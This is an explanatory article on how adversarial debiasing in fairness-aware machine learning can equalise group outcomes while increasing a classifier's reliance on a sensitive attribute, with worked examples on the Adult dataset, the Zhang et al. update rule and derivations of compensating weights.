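# Why adversarial debiasing can increase a model's reliance on the sensitive attribute, and what this shows about fairness interventions in training

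## What it means for a model to rely on a sensitive attribute

Adversarial debiasing trains a machine-learning model so that its predictions reveal as little as possible about a person's sex, race or other sensitive attribute, meaning a characteristic on which decisions should not unfairly depend. The model trains against a second model, which is trained to predict the attribute from the first model's output. The technique comes from algorithmic fairness, the branch of machine learning that deals with automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Adversarial debiasing can bring the outcomes of different groups closer together, but it can also make the model use the sensitive attribute more than it did before. These two effects are compatible, and explaining why requires a careful definition of what it means for a model to "use" an attribute.

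### Classifiers, sensitive attributes and proxies

A classifier is a function that takes facts about a case, called features, and returns a yes-or-no prediction. Most classifiers compute a score and predict "yes" if it exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the function until its predictions fit past cases whose true answer, called the label, is known. For example, a classifier might use an adult's age, education, occupation, weekly hours, marital status and sex to predict whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. Sex is the sensitive attribute, written A. The label is Y, with Y = 1 for a high earner, and the prediction is Ŷ.

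Much fairness research uses this task. The dataset, Adult, covers 48,842 people from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, with 14 features each. COMPAS, another standard dataset, holds the demographics, criminal records and risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the usual task is to predict whether police re-arrest a defendant within two years. CelebA, introduced in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014), holds about 200,000 photographs of 10,000 celebrities, with labels for 40 attributes, including "Male". In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Fabris, Messina and colleagues surveyed fairness research from 2014 to mid-2021 and counted 118 articles that use Adult, 81 that use COMPAS and 16 that use CelebA.

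Results on the Adult dataset need some caution because they can depend on where its income threshold is set. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the dataset from Census records and found that the $50,000 threshold was at the 76th percentile of all incomes in 1994 but the 89th percentile among women, so nearly nine in ten women in the data fall below it. When they moved the threshold to around $25,000, equalising outcomes between groups reduced a model's accuracy considerably more than it did at $50,000.

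Deleting the sex column may not stop a classifier from using sex, because other features usually contain the same information. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) rejects this approach, known as "fairness through unawareness", for that reason. A feature that is correlated with the sensitive attribute, and so carries information about it, is a proxy. The Adult dataset has an obvious proxy for sex in its family relationship column, whose possible entries include "husband" and "wife".

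Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how strong the proxies are by training a simple model to predict the sensitive attribute from all the other features. Its AUC for sex in Adult was 0.93. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen member of one group above a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For race in COMPAS the AUC was only 0.69, so deleting race there should hide it much better than deleting sex does in Adult.

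Deleting the proxies as well would often remove information about the label. In the Adult dataset, according to the same paper, 44.5% of married people earn more than $50,000, compared with 6.7% of unmarried people, so removing marital status gives a classifier less information about income as well as sex.

### Demographic parity and equalised odds

Before asking how a model treats groups, researchers usually ask how its outcomes compare between them. Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive predictions in every group:

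P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equalised odds makes the comparison separately among people with the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 1, this means that the true positive rate, the share of actual high earners whom the classifier identifies, is the same for men and women. For y = 0, it means that the false positive rate, the share of other people whom the classifier wrongly labels as high earners, is also the same for both.

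A table of counts shows how the two criteria can give different results. The classifier is invented, but the shares of high earners, 31% of men and 11% of women, are those that Ceccon and colleagues report for the Adult dataset.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| All people | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High earners | 310 | 110 |
| High earners with a positive prediction | 186 | 66 |
| Other people | 690 | 890 |
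| Other people with a positive prediction | 69 | 89 |
| All positive predictions | 255 | 155 |

The true positive rate is 60% for both men (186 of 310) and women (66 of 110), and the false positive rate is 10% for both, so equalised odds holds. Demographic parity fails, since 25.5% of men and 15.5% of women get a positive prediction.

If a share p of a group are high earners, the group's rate of positive predictions is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When each rate is the same across groups, the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions is (TPR − FPR) times the gap in p, here 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. This gap is zero only if the groups contain equal shares of high earners, or if TPR equals FPR, in which case the prediction carries no information about income.

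Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds partly because they thought demographic parity was a poor criterion. Parity rules out even a perfect predictor whenever the groups really differ in Y, and it lets a decision-maker accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other as long as the acceptance rates match. But their argument depends on the labels being sound, so anyone who thinks the recorded labels reflect past discrimination has a reason to prefer parity. COMPAS is the standard example, since its labels record arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits offences.

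Both criteria are what Hardt and colleagues call "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on the joint statistics of Y, Ŷ and A. If two classifiers produce the same table of counts for these variables, they either both satisfy a criterion or both fail it, regardless of how they compute their predictions.

### Reliance and statistical dependence

A model relies on the sensitive attribute to the extent that its output changes when that attribute changes and every other input stays fixed. If f(x, A) is the model's score for a person with sensitive attribute A and other features x, its reliance for that person is the difference between f(x, 1) and f(x, 0). Statistical dependence, by contrast, is how much outputs differ between groups in the population, whichever inputs cause the difference.

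Suppose, with invented numbers, that men work 44 hours a week on average and women 36, with the same spread around each average, and let A be 1 for women and 0 for men. One possible score for predicting income is just the hours worked:

score = H

Changing a person's recorded sex does nothing to this score. Men still average eight points more than women, so any threshold in the usual range will pass more men. There is statistical dependence here and no reliance. Now add a term for sex:

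score = H + 8A

Changing the recorded sex now moves the score by eight points. But both groups average 44 and their spreads match, so the same share of men and women pass at any threshold. The model therefore satisfies demographic parity exactly, even though it relies on sex. The eight points cancel a group difference that the hours would otherwise bring into the score. "Compensating use" here means using an attribute, or a proxy for it, to cancel a difference in this way.

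Dependence without reliance is easy to find in real models. In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) took a neural network trained on the Adult dataset and retrained it with a penalty on any change in output when they flipped the entry for sex. The reliance disappeared, but the gap in positive predictions between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184, and the old and new models agreed on more than 98% of the test cases. The retrained network relied more on marital status and relationship instead.

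Proxies can also cancel each other out in a model that doesn't take the sensitive attribute as an input. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) construct a model that adds two features. In one group, the first feature lies between −3 and −1 and the second averages 2. In the other group, the two distributions are swapped. The sum therefore has the same distribution in both groups and demographic parity holds, even though either feature alone strongly indicates group membership.

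### Treatment disparity and impact disparity

Much of the literature describes the same contrast in terms from US employment law. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) uses "treatment disparity" for a model formally treating members of different groups differently, and "impact disparity" for outcomes that differ between groups, intended or not. In the hours example, H has impact disparity and H + 8A has treatment disparity.

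These terms are meant to separate the technical notions from the legal concepts of disparate treatment and disparate impact. Legal disparate treatment also covers intentional discrimination through a proxy, such as literacy tests for voters. Disparate impact concerns practices that appear neutral but have an unjustified adverse effect, and a gap in outcomes alone does not show whether the effect is justified. A model can therefore pass the technical test and fail the legal one, or the reverse.

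An example from the same paper shows that the technical test may guarantee little. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job candidates whose past hiring had depended only on experience. The men averaged 11 years of experience and the women 5. The women also had longer hair, which had not affected hiring. They then applied a method that uses sex during training to equalise hiring rates but produces a classifier with no access to it. The resulting hiring rates were nearly equal because the classifier favoured long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and favoured several long-haired men who would not have been hired on experience alone.

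In the extreme case, the proxies determine the attribute, so that A = g(x) for some function g. Any model f(x, A) can then be replaced by f(x, g(x)), which does not take A as an input but gives every actual person the same score as the original. By the definition above, the second model does not rely on A, yet it seems no less objectionable. An assessment of a model should therefore consider its use of proxies as well as its reliance on A.

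### Attributing a prediction to its features

In the hours example, we can see the model's reliance directly in its formula. This isn't possible in a neural network with thousands of weights, so researchers use feature attribution, which splits a model's output into one contribution per feature. The most common method is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

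Here the features are the players. For a given person and a set S of features, let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S take that person's values and the remaining features vary as they do in the population. The Shapley value of feature i, out of n features, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The second bracket is the change in output on adding feature i to the set. The first is the fraction of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The value is thus the average change that feature i makes, over every order in which one could add the features. The contributions also add up: as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) sets out, a person's Shapley values plus the model's average output equal the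 model's output for that person.

For a linear model, one that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, the formula collapses. Adding feature i to any set replaces its average μᵢ with the person's own value xᵢ, and the output moves by the same amount whatever else is in the set. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the result, with βᵢ for the weight:

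φᵢ = βᵢ (xᵢ − μᵢ)

The sign of an attribution matters for fairness, as well as its size. Suppose the original model was H − 2A, which subtracts two points from women's scores in addition to the effect of their shorter hours. With equal numbers of men and women, the average of A is 0.5, so sex contributes −2 × (1 − 0.5) = −1 to every woman's score and +1 to every man's. In the model H + 8A, sex contributes +4 to every woman's score and −4 to every man's. A woman who works the female average of 36 hours gets −4 from her hours and +4 from her sex, so her score equals the population average. The attribution to sex is four times as large as in the original model, but it now raises women's scores instead of lowering them.

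When features are correlated, a feature's score depends on how v(S) treats the features outside S. The definition above lets them vary independently of the features in S, so a feature that the model never uses scores exactly zero. This definition therefore tracks reliance. An alternative, which does not, lets the outside features vary only as they do among people who share the values in S. Chen and colleagues compared the two on a model that predicts five-year mortality without access to body mass index. Body mass index scored zero under the first definition, but under the alternative it received a share of the credit because it correlates with waist circumference and other inputs.

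An attribution of zero does not guarantee equal outcomes in either version. In another example from Mougan and colleagues, a feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, the sensitive attribute is its square, and a linear model uses only the feature. Both versions give the attribute an attribution of zero. But scores are spread twice as widely when the attribute is 4 as when it is 1, so a high threshold would select only people whose attribute is 4.

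### The apparent paradox

Changing the score from H − 2A to H + 8A closes a ten-point gap between the average scores of men and women, but makes the score four times as sensitive to a person's sex. Something similar happens in trained networks. After Begley and colleagues applied adversarial debiasing to a model on the Adult dataset, the sex and relationship features almost exactly offset the group difference from marital status and the other features.

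Whether such a model is fairer depends on the standard. It is a clear improvement by demographic parity, which depends only on the rate of positive predictions in each group. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, sets a stricter standard, under which a model's internal logic should not depend on group membership either directly or through proxies. On that view, biases that cancel in the total are still biases, and people in different groups still face different rules. A defender of the debiased model can answer that its rule for sex offsets a disadvantage the other inputs would have imposed, and that without this correction the model would have been blind to sex and worse for women.

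So does adversarial debiasing remove bias from a model, or does it relocate the bias from the outcomes to the rule that produces them?

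## How adversarial debiasing trains a classifier

Adversarial debiasing can remove bias or relocate it, depending partly on what its training procedure rewards. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) proposed the standard procedure in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*. It trains the classifier, called the predictor, to do its task well while making a second model, called the adversary, as bad as possible at estimating the sensitive attribute. They note in a footnote that "debias" may not be quite the right word, since some bias can remain.

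### Two losses and one update

Each model has weights, which training adjusts, and a loss, which measures how wrong its estimates are. The predictor has weights W and a loss L_P for its errors in predicting the label Y. The adversary has weights U and a loss L_A for its errors in predicting the sensitive attribute A. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient of a loss, which is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest. It ordinarily moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

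The adversary trains in this ordinary way. The predictor's update is more complicated because L_A depends on W as well as on U. The predictor's output is the adversary's input, so changing W makes A easier or harder to estimate. The adversary receives the predictor's score, such as a probability of 0.7, instead of the final yes-or-no decision because a small change in W usually leaves the decision unchanged. The decision alone would therefore give the algorithm no gradient for updating W.

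Let g be the gradient of L_P with respect to W, and h the gradient of L_A with respect to W. An ordinary classifier with step size η would change its weights by −ηg. Adversarial debiasing changes them by

ΔW = −η (g − proj_h g − αh), where proj_h g = (g·h / h·h) h

The term g reduces prediction error. The projection, proj_h g, is the part of g that lies along h, and subtracting it prevents a gain in accuracy from also lowering the adversary's loss. The term −αh moves the weights in a direction that raises the adversary's loss, and the adversary weight α sets how strongly.

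For small steps, the update changes the adversary's loss by about ηα‖h‖², which is never negative. Without the projection, the change would be about η(α‖h‖² − g·h), so the predictor would help the adversary whenever g·h exceeded α‖h‖². With the projection but no −αh, the change would be about zero. Zhang and colleagues include −αh because training on random batches is noisy, and without this term the predictor would probably still end up helping the adversary.

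Suppose a predictor has two weights, with g = (2, 1) and h = (1, 0). The first weight affects both losses and the second affects only L_P. An ordinary step would lower L_P by 5η and L_A by 2η. The projection removes (2, 0) from g, so with α = 0 only the second weight changes, which lowers L_P by η and leaves L_A the same. With α = 1 the step is η(1, −1), which raises both L_A and L_P by η. A large adversary weight can therefore make the predictor worse at its task.

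### What the adversary receives

The fairness criterion determines the adversary's inputs. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the predictor's score, and for equalised odds it also receives the true label. In the Adult data, income is informative about sex, so this second adversary will learn something about sex from the income label whatever the predictor does. The predictor can only affect how much more the adversary learns from the score. Equality of opportunity, a weaker criterion than equalised odds, requires only equal true positive rates, so the adversary trains only on cases where Y = 1.

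The full algorithm looks like this:

```
start with random predictor weights W and adversary weights U
for each training step:
    take a batch of cases (x, y, a)
    score = predictor(x; W)            # x may or may not include a

    if the criterion is demographic parity:
        guess = adversary(score; U)
    if the criterion is equalised odds:
        guess = adversary(score, y; U)

    L_P = loss(score, y)
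    L_A = loss(guess, a)

    g = gradient of L_P with respect to W
    h = gradient of L_A with respect to W
    k = gradient of L_A with respect to U
    p = (g·h / h·h) h                  # zero if h is zero

    W = W − step_P × (g − p − α h)
    U = U − step_A × k
```

After training, the user discards the adversary and keeps the predictor.

The algorithm needs A for every training case because the adversary has to learn from it. Zhang and colleagues write that the predictor usually has access to A too, but that this is not strictly necessary. Minatel, Parmezan and colleagues, in *Assessing the Role of Sensitive Attributes in Adversarial Debiasing*, let the user choose whether to include A among the predictor's inputs. Users can easily make that choice without noticing. *Adversarial Mitigation*, a tutorial in the documentation of the open-source fairness toolkit Fairlearn, copies the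 sex column for the adversary and leaves the original column among the predictor's inputs.

### The 2018 result on Adult

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the Adult income task, with equalised odds as the criterion and sex among the listed features. They trained a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, once with debiasing and once without. With debiasing, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates for men and women became nearly equal. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts for the 16,281 test cases.

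| | Women, ordinary | Women, debiased | Men, ordinary | Men, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Positive predictions | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |

The remaining differences in error rates were not statistically significant. But the gap in true positive rates closed because the debiased model identified 222 fewer high-earning men, while the number of high-earning women it identified rose only from 325 to 327. Nearly all the women who gained positive predictions earned $50,000 or less. A ten-point gap in positive predictions remained, which equalised odds permits.

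At first, training often stopped at poor solutions that were closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. Zhang and colleagues got better results by raising α with the square root of the number of steps while shrinking the predictor's step size.

### Adversaries on an internal layer

An adversary can also take its input from an internal layer, one of the sets of numbers that a neural network computes between its inputs and its output. Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey (2015), Alex Beutel and colleagues (2017) and David Madras and colleagues (2018) developed methods that do this. The usual aim is to produce a representation of each person that helps with prediction but does not reveal the sensitive attribute, so that other people can build models on it.

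Many of these versions use gradient reversal, in which a layer passes its input forward unchanged but multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ on the way back. The layers below it then change by −η(g − λh), which is the 2018 update without the projection. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) reports an experiment on Adult with the adversary on the last hidden layer. As the adversary's weight increased, the parity gap fell sharply and prediction error rose.

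Removing information about A from an internal layer is a stronger requirement than removing it from the output. If a layer contains no information about A, nothing computed from that layer alone can contain any. But a network can carry information about A through its internal layers and remove it only at the end, so researchers examine those layers with separate classifiers called probes.

Toolkits differ in where they attach the adversary and what they let the user choose. AIF360, an open-source toolkit that IBM researchers launched in 2018, attaches it to the classifier's output. In the source code of an early release, the adversary always receives the true label as well as the score, which is the set-up for equalised odds, although the accompanying description mentions only predictions. AIF360's current documentation lists no setting for the fairness criterion. Fairlearn also attaches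 the adversary to the output, but it offers both equalised odds and demographic parity, with demographic parity as the default. Critical Data's *Adversarial Debiasing (M04)* cites Zhang and colleagues for a tool that applies gradient reversal to an internal representation. Two studies of "adversarial debiasing" may therefore have tested different methods.

### What success guarantees

Suppose the adversary's loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. An adversary that ignores the predictor and assigns each group a probability equal to its share of the population has a loss of H(A), the entropy of the sensitive attribute. If two-thirds of people are men, H(A) is about 0.64 nats, the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms.

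For demographic parity, the best possible adversary has a loss of H(A | Ŷ), where Ŷ here is the predictor's score. This is the uncertainty about A that remains once the score is known. It equals H(A) if the score and A are independent, and is smaller otherwise. So if the best adversary's loss is H(A), the scores have the same distribution in every group, and demographic parity holds at any threshold. The argument for equalised odds is the same, with H(A | Y) as the chance level.

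This guarantee depends on training reaching that point. Zhang and colleagues prove that if both models converge, the adversary gains no advantage from the predictor's output. But their proof assumes that L_A is convex in U and concave in W, which they acknowledge is not true of most neural networks. The Alan Turing Institute's *Adversarial Debiasing*, a guide for practitioners, lists the lack of a formal guarantee among the technique's limitations.

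Even when adversarial training succeeds completely, the classifier may still rely on the sensitive attribute. Neither loss contains f(x, 1) − f(x, 0), so nothing in the training objective penalises use of the attribute. In the working-hours example, no adversary can beat chance against the score H + 8A, even though that score relies on sex. Moving the adversary to an internal layer would not help, because that layer could also compute H + 8A. An adversary could beat chance against the score H, which omits the term for sex. In a synthetic example in the 2018 paper, the debiased predictor uses the attribute.

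### A limit on inferring the attribute

The guarantee also applies to privacy. In *On the Alignment of Group Fairness with Attribute Privacy*, Aalmoes, Duddu and Boutet (2022) consider an attacker who tries to infer a person's race or sex from only a model's output for that person. They measure the attack by its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies in the two groups, so guessing gets 50%. They prove that a model's scores are independent of A if and only if no attack on the scores can beat 50%.

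For yes-or-no predictions, they derive an exact limit:

best balanced accuracy = ½ (1 + |P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)|)

The proof only has to cover four rules, because an attacker who sees only a yes or no can always guess "man", always guess "woman", guess "man" only after a yes, or guess "man" only after a no. The two constant guesses score 50%, and the better of the other two rules gives the formula.

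The formula gives 55% for the invented classifier that made positive predictions for 25.5% of men and 15.5% of women. That classifier satisfied equalised odds, so equalised odds does not always prevent inference. Aalmoes and colleagues prove that it prevents inference only if the groups have equal shares of positive labels or the predictions carry no information about the label.

In their experiments on census data, an attack inferred sex from an ordinary model's scores with 68% balanced accuracy. Adversarial debiasing brought this close to 50%, but the model also became significantly less accurate at its own task. These models did not take race or sex as inputs, but the theorems also apply to models that do, because they concern only outputs. The theorems do not cover an attacker who has the person's other data and can infer sex without the model's output, for example by reading "husband"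 in the relationship column.

### Weak adversaries

The guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, and actual adversaries may fall well short. Zhang and colleagues note that if the adversary can only fit straight lines, successful debiasing shows only that the output has no linear relationship with A. In the earlier example, the model's single feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the sensitive attribute is the square of that feature. A linear adversary would find no relationship between the model's scores and the attribute because positive and negative values cancel, but an adversary that could take absolute values would infer the attribute every time.

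An attack can also look weak because of how researchers measure it. In the census experiment, the attack that reached 68% scored only 56% with the standard cut-off of 0.5, which is poorly suited to data with twice as many men as women.

Comparing the adversary's loss with its chance level is more informative, but a loss at chance could mean either that the predictor hides A or that the adversary is broken. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that predict students' answers, tried to separate these explanations by varying the strength of gradient reversal. At full strength, the adversary's loss was within 0.005 nats of chance. At a tenth of that strength, one model's adversary reached a loss of 0.666, below the chance level of 0.692, so it could learn. Another architecture's adversary learned nothing even at the lower strength, which makes that architecture's result harder to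 interpret.

### Choosing the adversary weight

If α is too low, the predictor mostly ignores the adversary. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) recommends choosing α by cross-fitting, which means training with several values on part of the labelled data and then comparing error and bias on the rest. There is no standard starting value. The default is 0.1 in AIF360 and 1 in Fairlearn, while the schedule from the 2018 paper reaches 100 after 10,000 steps.

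Pushing hard for parity can make the predictor almost useless. In *Retiring ΔDP*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023) put an adversary on the output of a neural network for the Adult task. The gap in positive predictions between men and women fell from 21.8 points to 0.3, but accuracy fell from 85.5% to 76.3%, close to the roughly 75% that would come from predicting that nobody earns more than $50,000. The score distributions for men and women remained far apart on average and varied greatly between runs, so the near-zero gap at one threshold did not mean that the scores were independent of sex. On a larger and more recent census dataset, the same method reduced the gap from 9.1 points to 0.3 and lowered accuracy by only 3.4 points.

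The weight is also an unreliable control. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments with several fairness methods on 14 datasets and found that a method's main setting generally controls the trade-off between fairness and performance. Adversarial debiasing appears to be the exception. Begley and colleagues repeated adversarial training five times for each of many settings on Adult and COMPAS, and accuracy varied widely among models with similar fairness. When they kept an existing model fixed and trained only a correction to it, accuracy varied much less, and the best results were about as accurate.

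### Overshooting parity

Training can also go past parity and reverse the gap. Suppose the adversary has learned that high scores indicate men. The predictor can raise the adversary's loss by lowering men's scores and raising women's. After the groups reach parity, the gradient still pushes men's scores down and women's up until the adversary's weights have adjusted. A larger α makes each push bigger. Eventually the adversary learns the opposite rule and the push reverses, so the gap can swing back and forth.

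In Fairlearn's tutorial, a model trained on Adult with default settings, including α = 1 and a single pass through the data, predicted a high income for 2% of women and 52% of men. This gap is more than double the one in the true labels. The tutorial then uses a different network and learning rate, trains for up to ten passes and raises α steadily. The new model predicted a high income for 26% of women and 13% of men. The tutorial correctly reports a much lower parity difference, but this metric is an absolute value, so it does not show that the favoured group changed from men to women.

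Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* shows a different result from a nearly identical script. The model predicted a high income for 60% of people after 50 steps, 5% after 100 and 9% after 150, when the run met its stopping rule. On the test data, it predicted a high income for 7% of women and 10% of men, although about 24% of people in the dataset have a high income. Under the script's schedule, α was about 4 when this run stopped and would have been about 17 after ten full passes. This fits the explanation that a large α overshoots, but the reversed model also trained for much longer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of α.

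Narrowing one gap can reverse another, so a reversed gap does not always mean that training has failed. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) limited the parity gap on Adult with a penalty instead of a debiasing adversary, and did not give their models sex as an input. (Their "adversarial training" is a separate technique that trains models on manipulated inputs to make them robust.) At a moderate limit, a neural network's gap in positive predictions fell from 18.3 to 10.0 points, still in men's favour. But its gap in true positive rates went from 8.7 points in men's favour to 8.7 points in women's, averaged over three runs that differed by several points. A smaller share of women than men in the data are high earners, so giving both groups the same rate of positive predictions requires a higher true positive rate or a higher false positive rate for women.

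## Why equalising outcomes can require using the attribute

In the working-hours example, a score that used sex satisfied demographic parity. Training can produce such a score because cancelling a group difference often reduces accuracy less than dropping the features that show it. An example with one feature besides the sensitive attribute is enough to derive the effect and find the condition under which it occurs.

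### A worked example

Let A be 0 or 1 with equal odds. There is one other feature, X, and a numerical outcome, Y:

X = A + e

Y = X + n

The noise terms e and n are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. X and Y are both one point higher on average in the group with A = 1. But A affects Y only through X, so A does not help predict Y once X is known.

The predictor with the lowest mean squared error is therefore X. It puts zero weight on A, so it does not rely on the attribute. It also fails demographic parity, because its scores average 1 in one group and 0 in the other.

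Now consider all linear predictors c + aX + bA and require parity. The average scores of the two groups differ by a + b, so parity needs b = −a. The score becomes c + a(X − A), which is c + ae, and its mean squared error is

¼ + (½ − c)² + (1 − a)² + 1

The ¼ is the variance of A and the final 1 is the variance of n, and no choice of weights can reduce either. The other two terms vanish when c = ½ and a = 1, so the best predictor is

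score = X − A + 0.5

The weight on A has gone from 0 to −1, so changing a person's recorded group now moves the score by one point.

This score, like H + 8A, is independent of A even though its formula contains A, because subtracting A from X leaves only the noise e. Similarly, if one of two equally precise thermometers reads a degree too high, you need to know which one took each reading to report temperatures that don't depend on the thermometer used.

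A predictor could also reach parity by ignoring X and giving everyone a score of 0.5. That would raise the mean squared error from 1 to 2.25, while subtracting A raises it only to 1.25. The adversary can do no better than chance against either predictor, but the one that uses A has the lower prediction loss.

The update rule of Zhang and colleagues pushes in the same direction. Suppose the adversary responds only to the gap in average scores, a + b, and has already lowered both weights by 0.1, to a = 0.9 and b = −0.1. The step that reduces the predictor's error fastest would raise both weights, a three times as fast as b. The projection removes the part of this step that would widen the gap. The rest of the step raises a and lowers b by equal amounts, and the process balances at a = 1 and b = −1.

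Non-linear predictors can't do better here. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) derives the best predictor of any form under demographic parity when A is available as an input. It takes a person's percentile within their own group, finds the unconstrained score at that percentile in every group, and averages these scores, weighted by group size. For example, someone with A = 1 and X = 2 is at the 84th percentile of their group. The 84th percentile of the other group is X = 1, so the parity score is 1.5, the same as X − A + 0.5 gives.

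### When reliance grows

Suppose the unconstrained predictor is wX + bA, leaving out the constant, and that X averages d points more when A = 1 but has the same spread in both groups. The gap in average scores is wd + b. The best predictor under parity keeps the weight w on X and subtracts this whole gap from the weight on A:

b − (wd + b) = −wd

The new weight on A does not depend on the original weight b. Reliance goes from |b| to |wd|, so it grows exactly when |wd| is greater than |b|, meaning the other features contribute more to the group difference than the attribute itself does. With several features, wd is the sum of each feature's weight times its gap, so terms with opposite signs can partly cancel and leave less for A to offset.

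| Unconstrained score | Gap in the other feature (d) | Weight on A before | Weight on A under parity | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | −1 | appears |
| H − 2A | −8 | −2 | +8 | grows fourfold |
| X + A | 1 | +1 | −1 | same size, opposite sign |
| X − 3A | −1 | −3 | +1 | falls by two-thirds |
| X + A | 0 | +1 | 0 | disappears |

The second row is the working-hours example, where A = 1 for women and women work eight fewer hours on average.

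The same correction appears in a theorem about a different problem. *Learning Representational Disparities* (Ravishankar, Shah and Neill, 2025) trains a network to find the changes that would make human decisions, such as the allocation of housing vouchers, produce equal outcomes. In the simplest case, where the decision depends only on the person's group, the paper proves that gradient descent from suitable starting weights learns a correction equal to minus the gap between the groups in log-odds. No other feature contributes to the gap, so wd is zero and the correction removes all reliance on the group. In the worked example, the whole gap comes from X, so the same kind of correction creates reliance on the group.

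As the parity constraint tightens, reliance on A can fall before it rises. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu (2025), in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint*, use the result that the best compromise is a weighted average of the unconstrained predictor and the parity predictor. If a fraction k of the original gap remains, the weight on A is kb − (1 − k)wd. For H − 2A, this is 8 − 10k, so closing the first fifth of the ten-point gap takes the weight from −2 to zero, and closing the rest takes it to +8. In the worked example, where b is zero, reliance grows from the start.

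Tierny and colleagues' parity model still uses the attribute, although they describe its coefficient as "nullified", because their formula gives each group its own intercept (the constant term in a linear model). When the spreads are equal, these intercepts differ by exactly −wd. When the spreads are unequal, the weights on the other features also differ by group, so compensating use can occur even when there is no gap in averages. Suppose X averages zero in two groups of equal size but has a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 2 in the second, and the unconstrained score is X. Under parity, a person with X = 2 scores 3 as a member of the first group and 1.5 as a member of the second.

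### The synthetic example of 2018

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on synthetic data similar to the worked example before they applied it to the Adult dataset. A is again 0 or 1 with equal probability. A hidden quantity V equals A plus standard normal noise. The predictor's inputs are A and X, where X is a noisy measurement of V. The label is "yes" if a second noisy measurement of V is above zero.

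An ordinary logistic regression learned roughly the score 0.7X + 0.7A. After adversarial debiasing for demographic parity, it learned roughly 0.6X − 0.6A + 0.6. X averages one point more when A = 1, so the condition above requires equal and opposite weights on X and A, which the debiased model has. Zhang and colleagues also explain that the negative weight balances the attribute's effect on X. They had described the goal as "effectively removing the direct signal" of the attribute from the model, but the debiased model reverses that signal.

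Changing a person's group moved the log-odds by 0.7 before debiasing and by 0.6 in the opposite direction after it, so the model's reliance on A fell slightly. This is expected because a score that does not reveal A predicts the label less well, which pulls the weights towards zero. The example shows that adversarial training can learn compensating use of A, but not that it increases reliance.

If the noise in X has variance s², the best linear prediction of V puts a weight of 1/(1 + s²) on X and s²/(1 + s²) on A. Zhang and colleagues used s² = 1, which makes these weights equal, so parity hardly changes the size of the weight on A in their example. With s² = 0.25, the weights would be 0.8 and 0.2, and parity would change the weight on A to −0.8, four times the size. With s² = 4, the weights would be 0.2 and 0.8, and parity would reduce the size of the weight on A to a quarter. So the better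 the other features measure what matters for the outcome, the less an ordinary model relies on the attribute and the more debiasing increases its use.

### From scores to decisions

The effect also appears in yes-or-no decisions. If the classifier in the worked example has to predict whether Y is above 0.5, the most accurate rule is to predict yes when X is above 0.5. This rule accepts 69% of the group with A = 1 and 31% of the other group, and changing only a person's recorded group would not change their decision.

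Under demographic parity, the most accurate rule uses a cut-off of 1 on X for the group with A = 1 and a cut-off of 0 for the other group. It accepts 50% of each group, but for the 34% of people whose X is between 0 and 1, the decision depends only on which group they are in.

The two cut-offs move by equal amounts only because the groups are the same size. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) shows that the shift for each group depends on the group's size, since moving the larger group's cut-off less preserves more accuracy. If 90% of people had A = 0, the best cut-offs would be about 0.41 for them and 1.41 for everyone else. The cut-offs would still be one point apart, but nearly all of the change would be to the smaller group's cut-off.

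Lipton and colleagues prove that group-specific cut-offs are optimal in general. Let p(x, A) be the true probability of a positive label for a person with features x and attribute A. Among all rules that satisfy demographic parity, the most accurate one accepts a person if p(x, A) is at least t_A, a cut-off that depends only on the group. A rule of the same form, with different cut-offs, is optimal if the law or the user allows a limited gap in acceptance rates, or if false positive rates must be equal.

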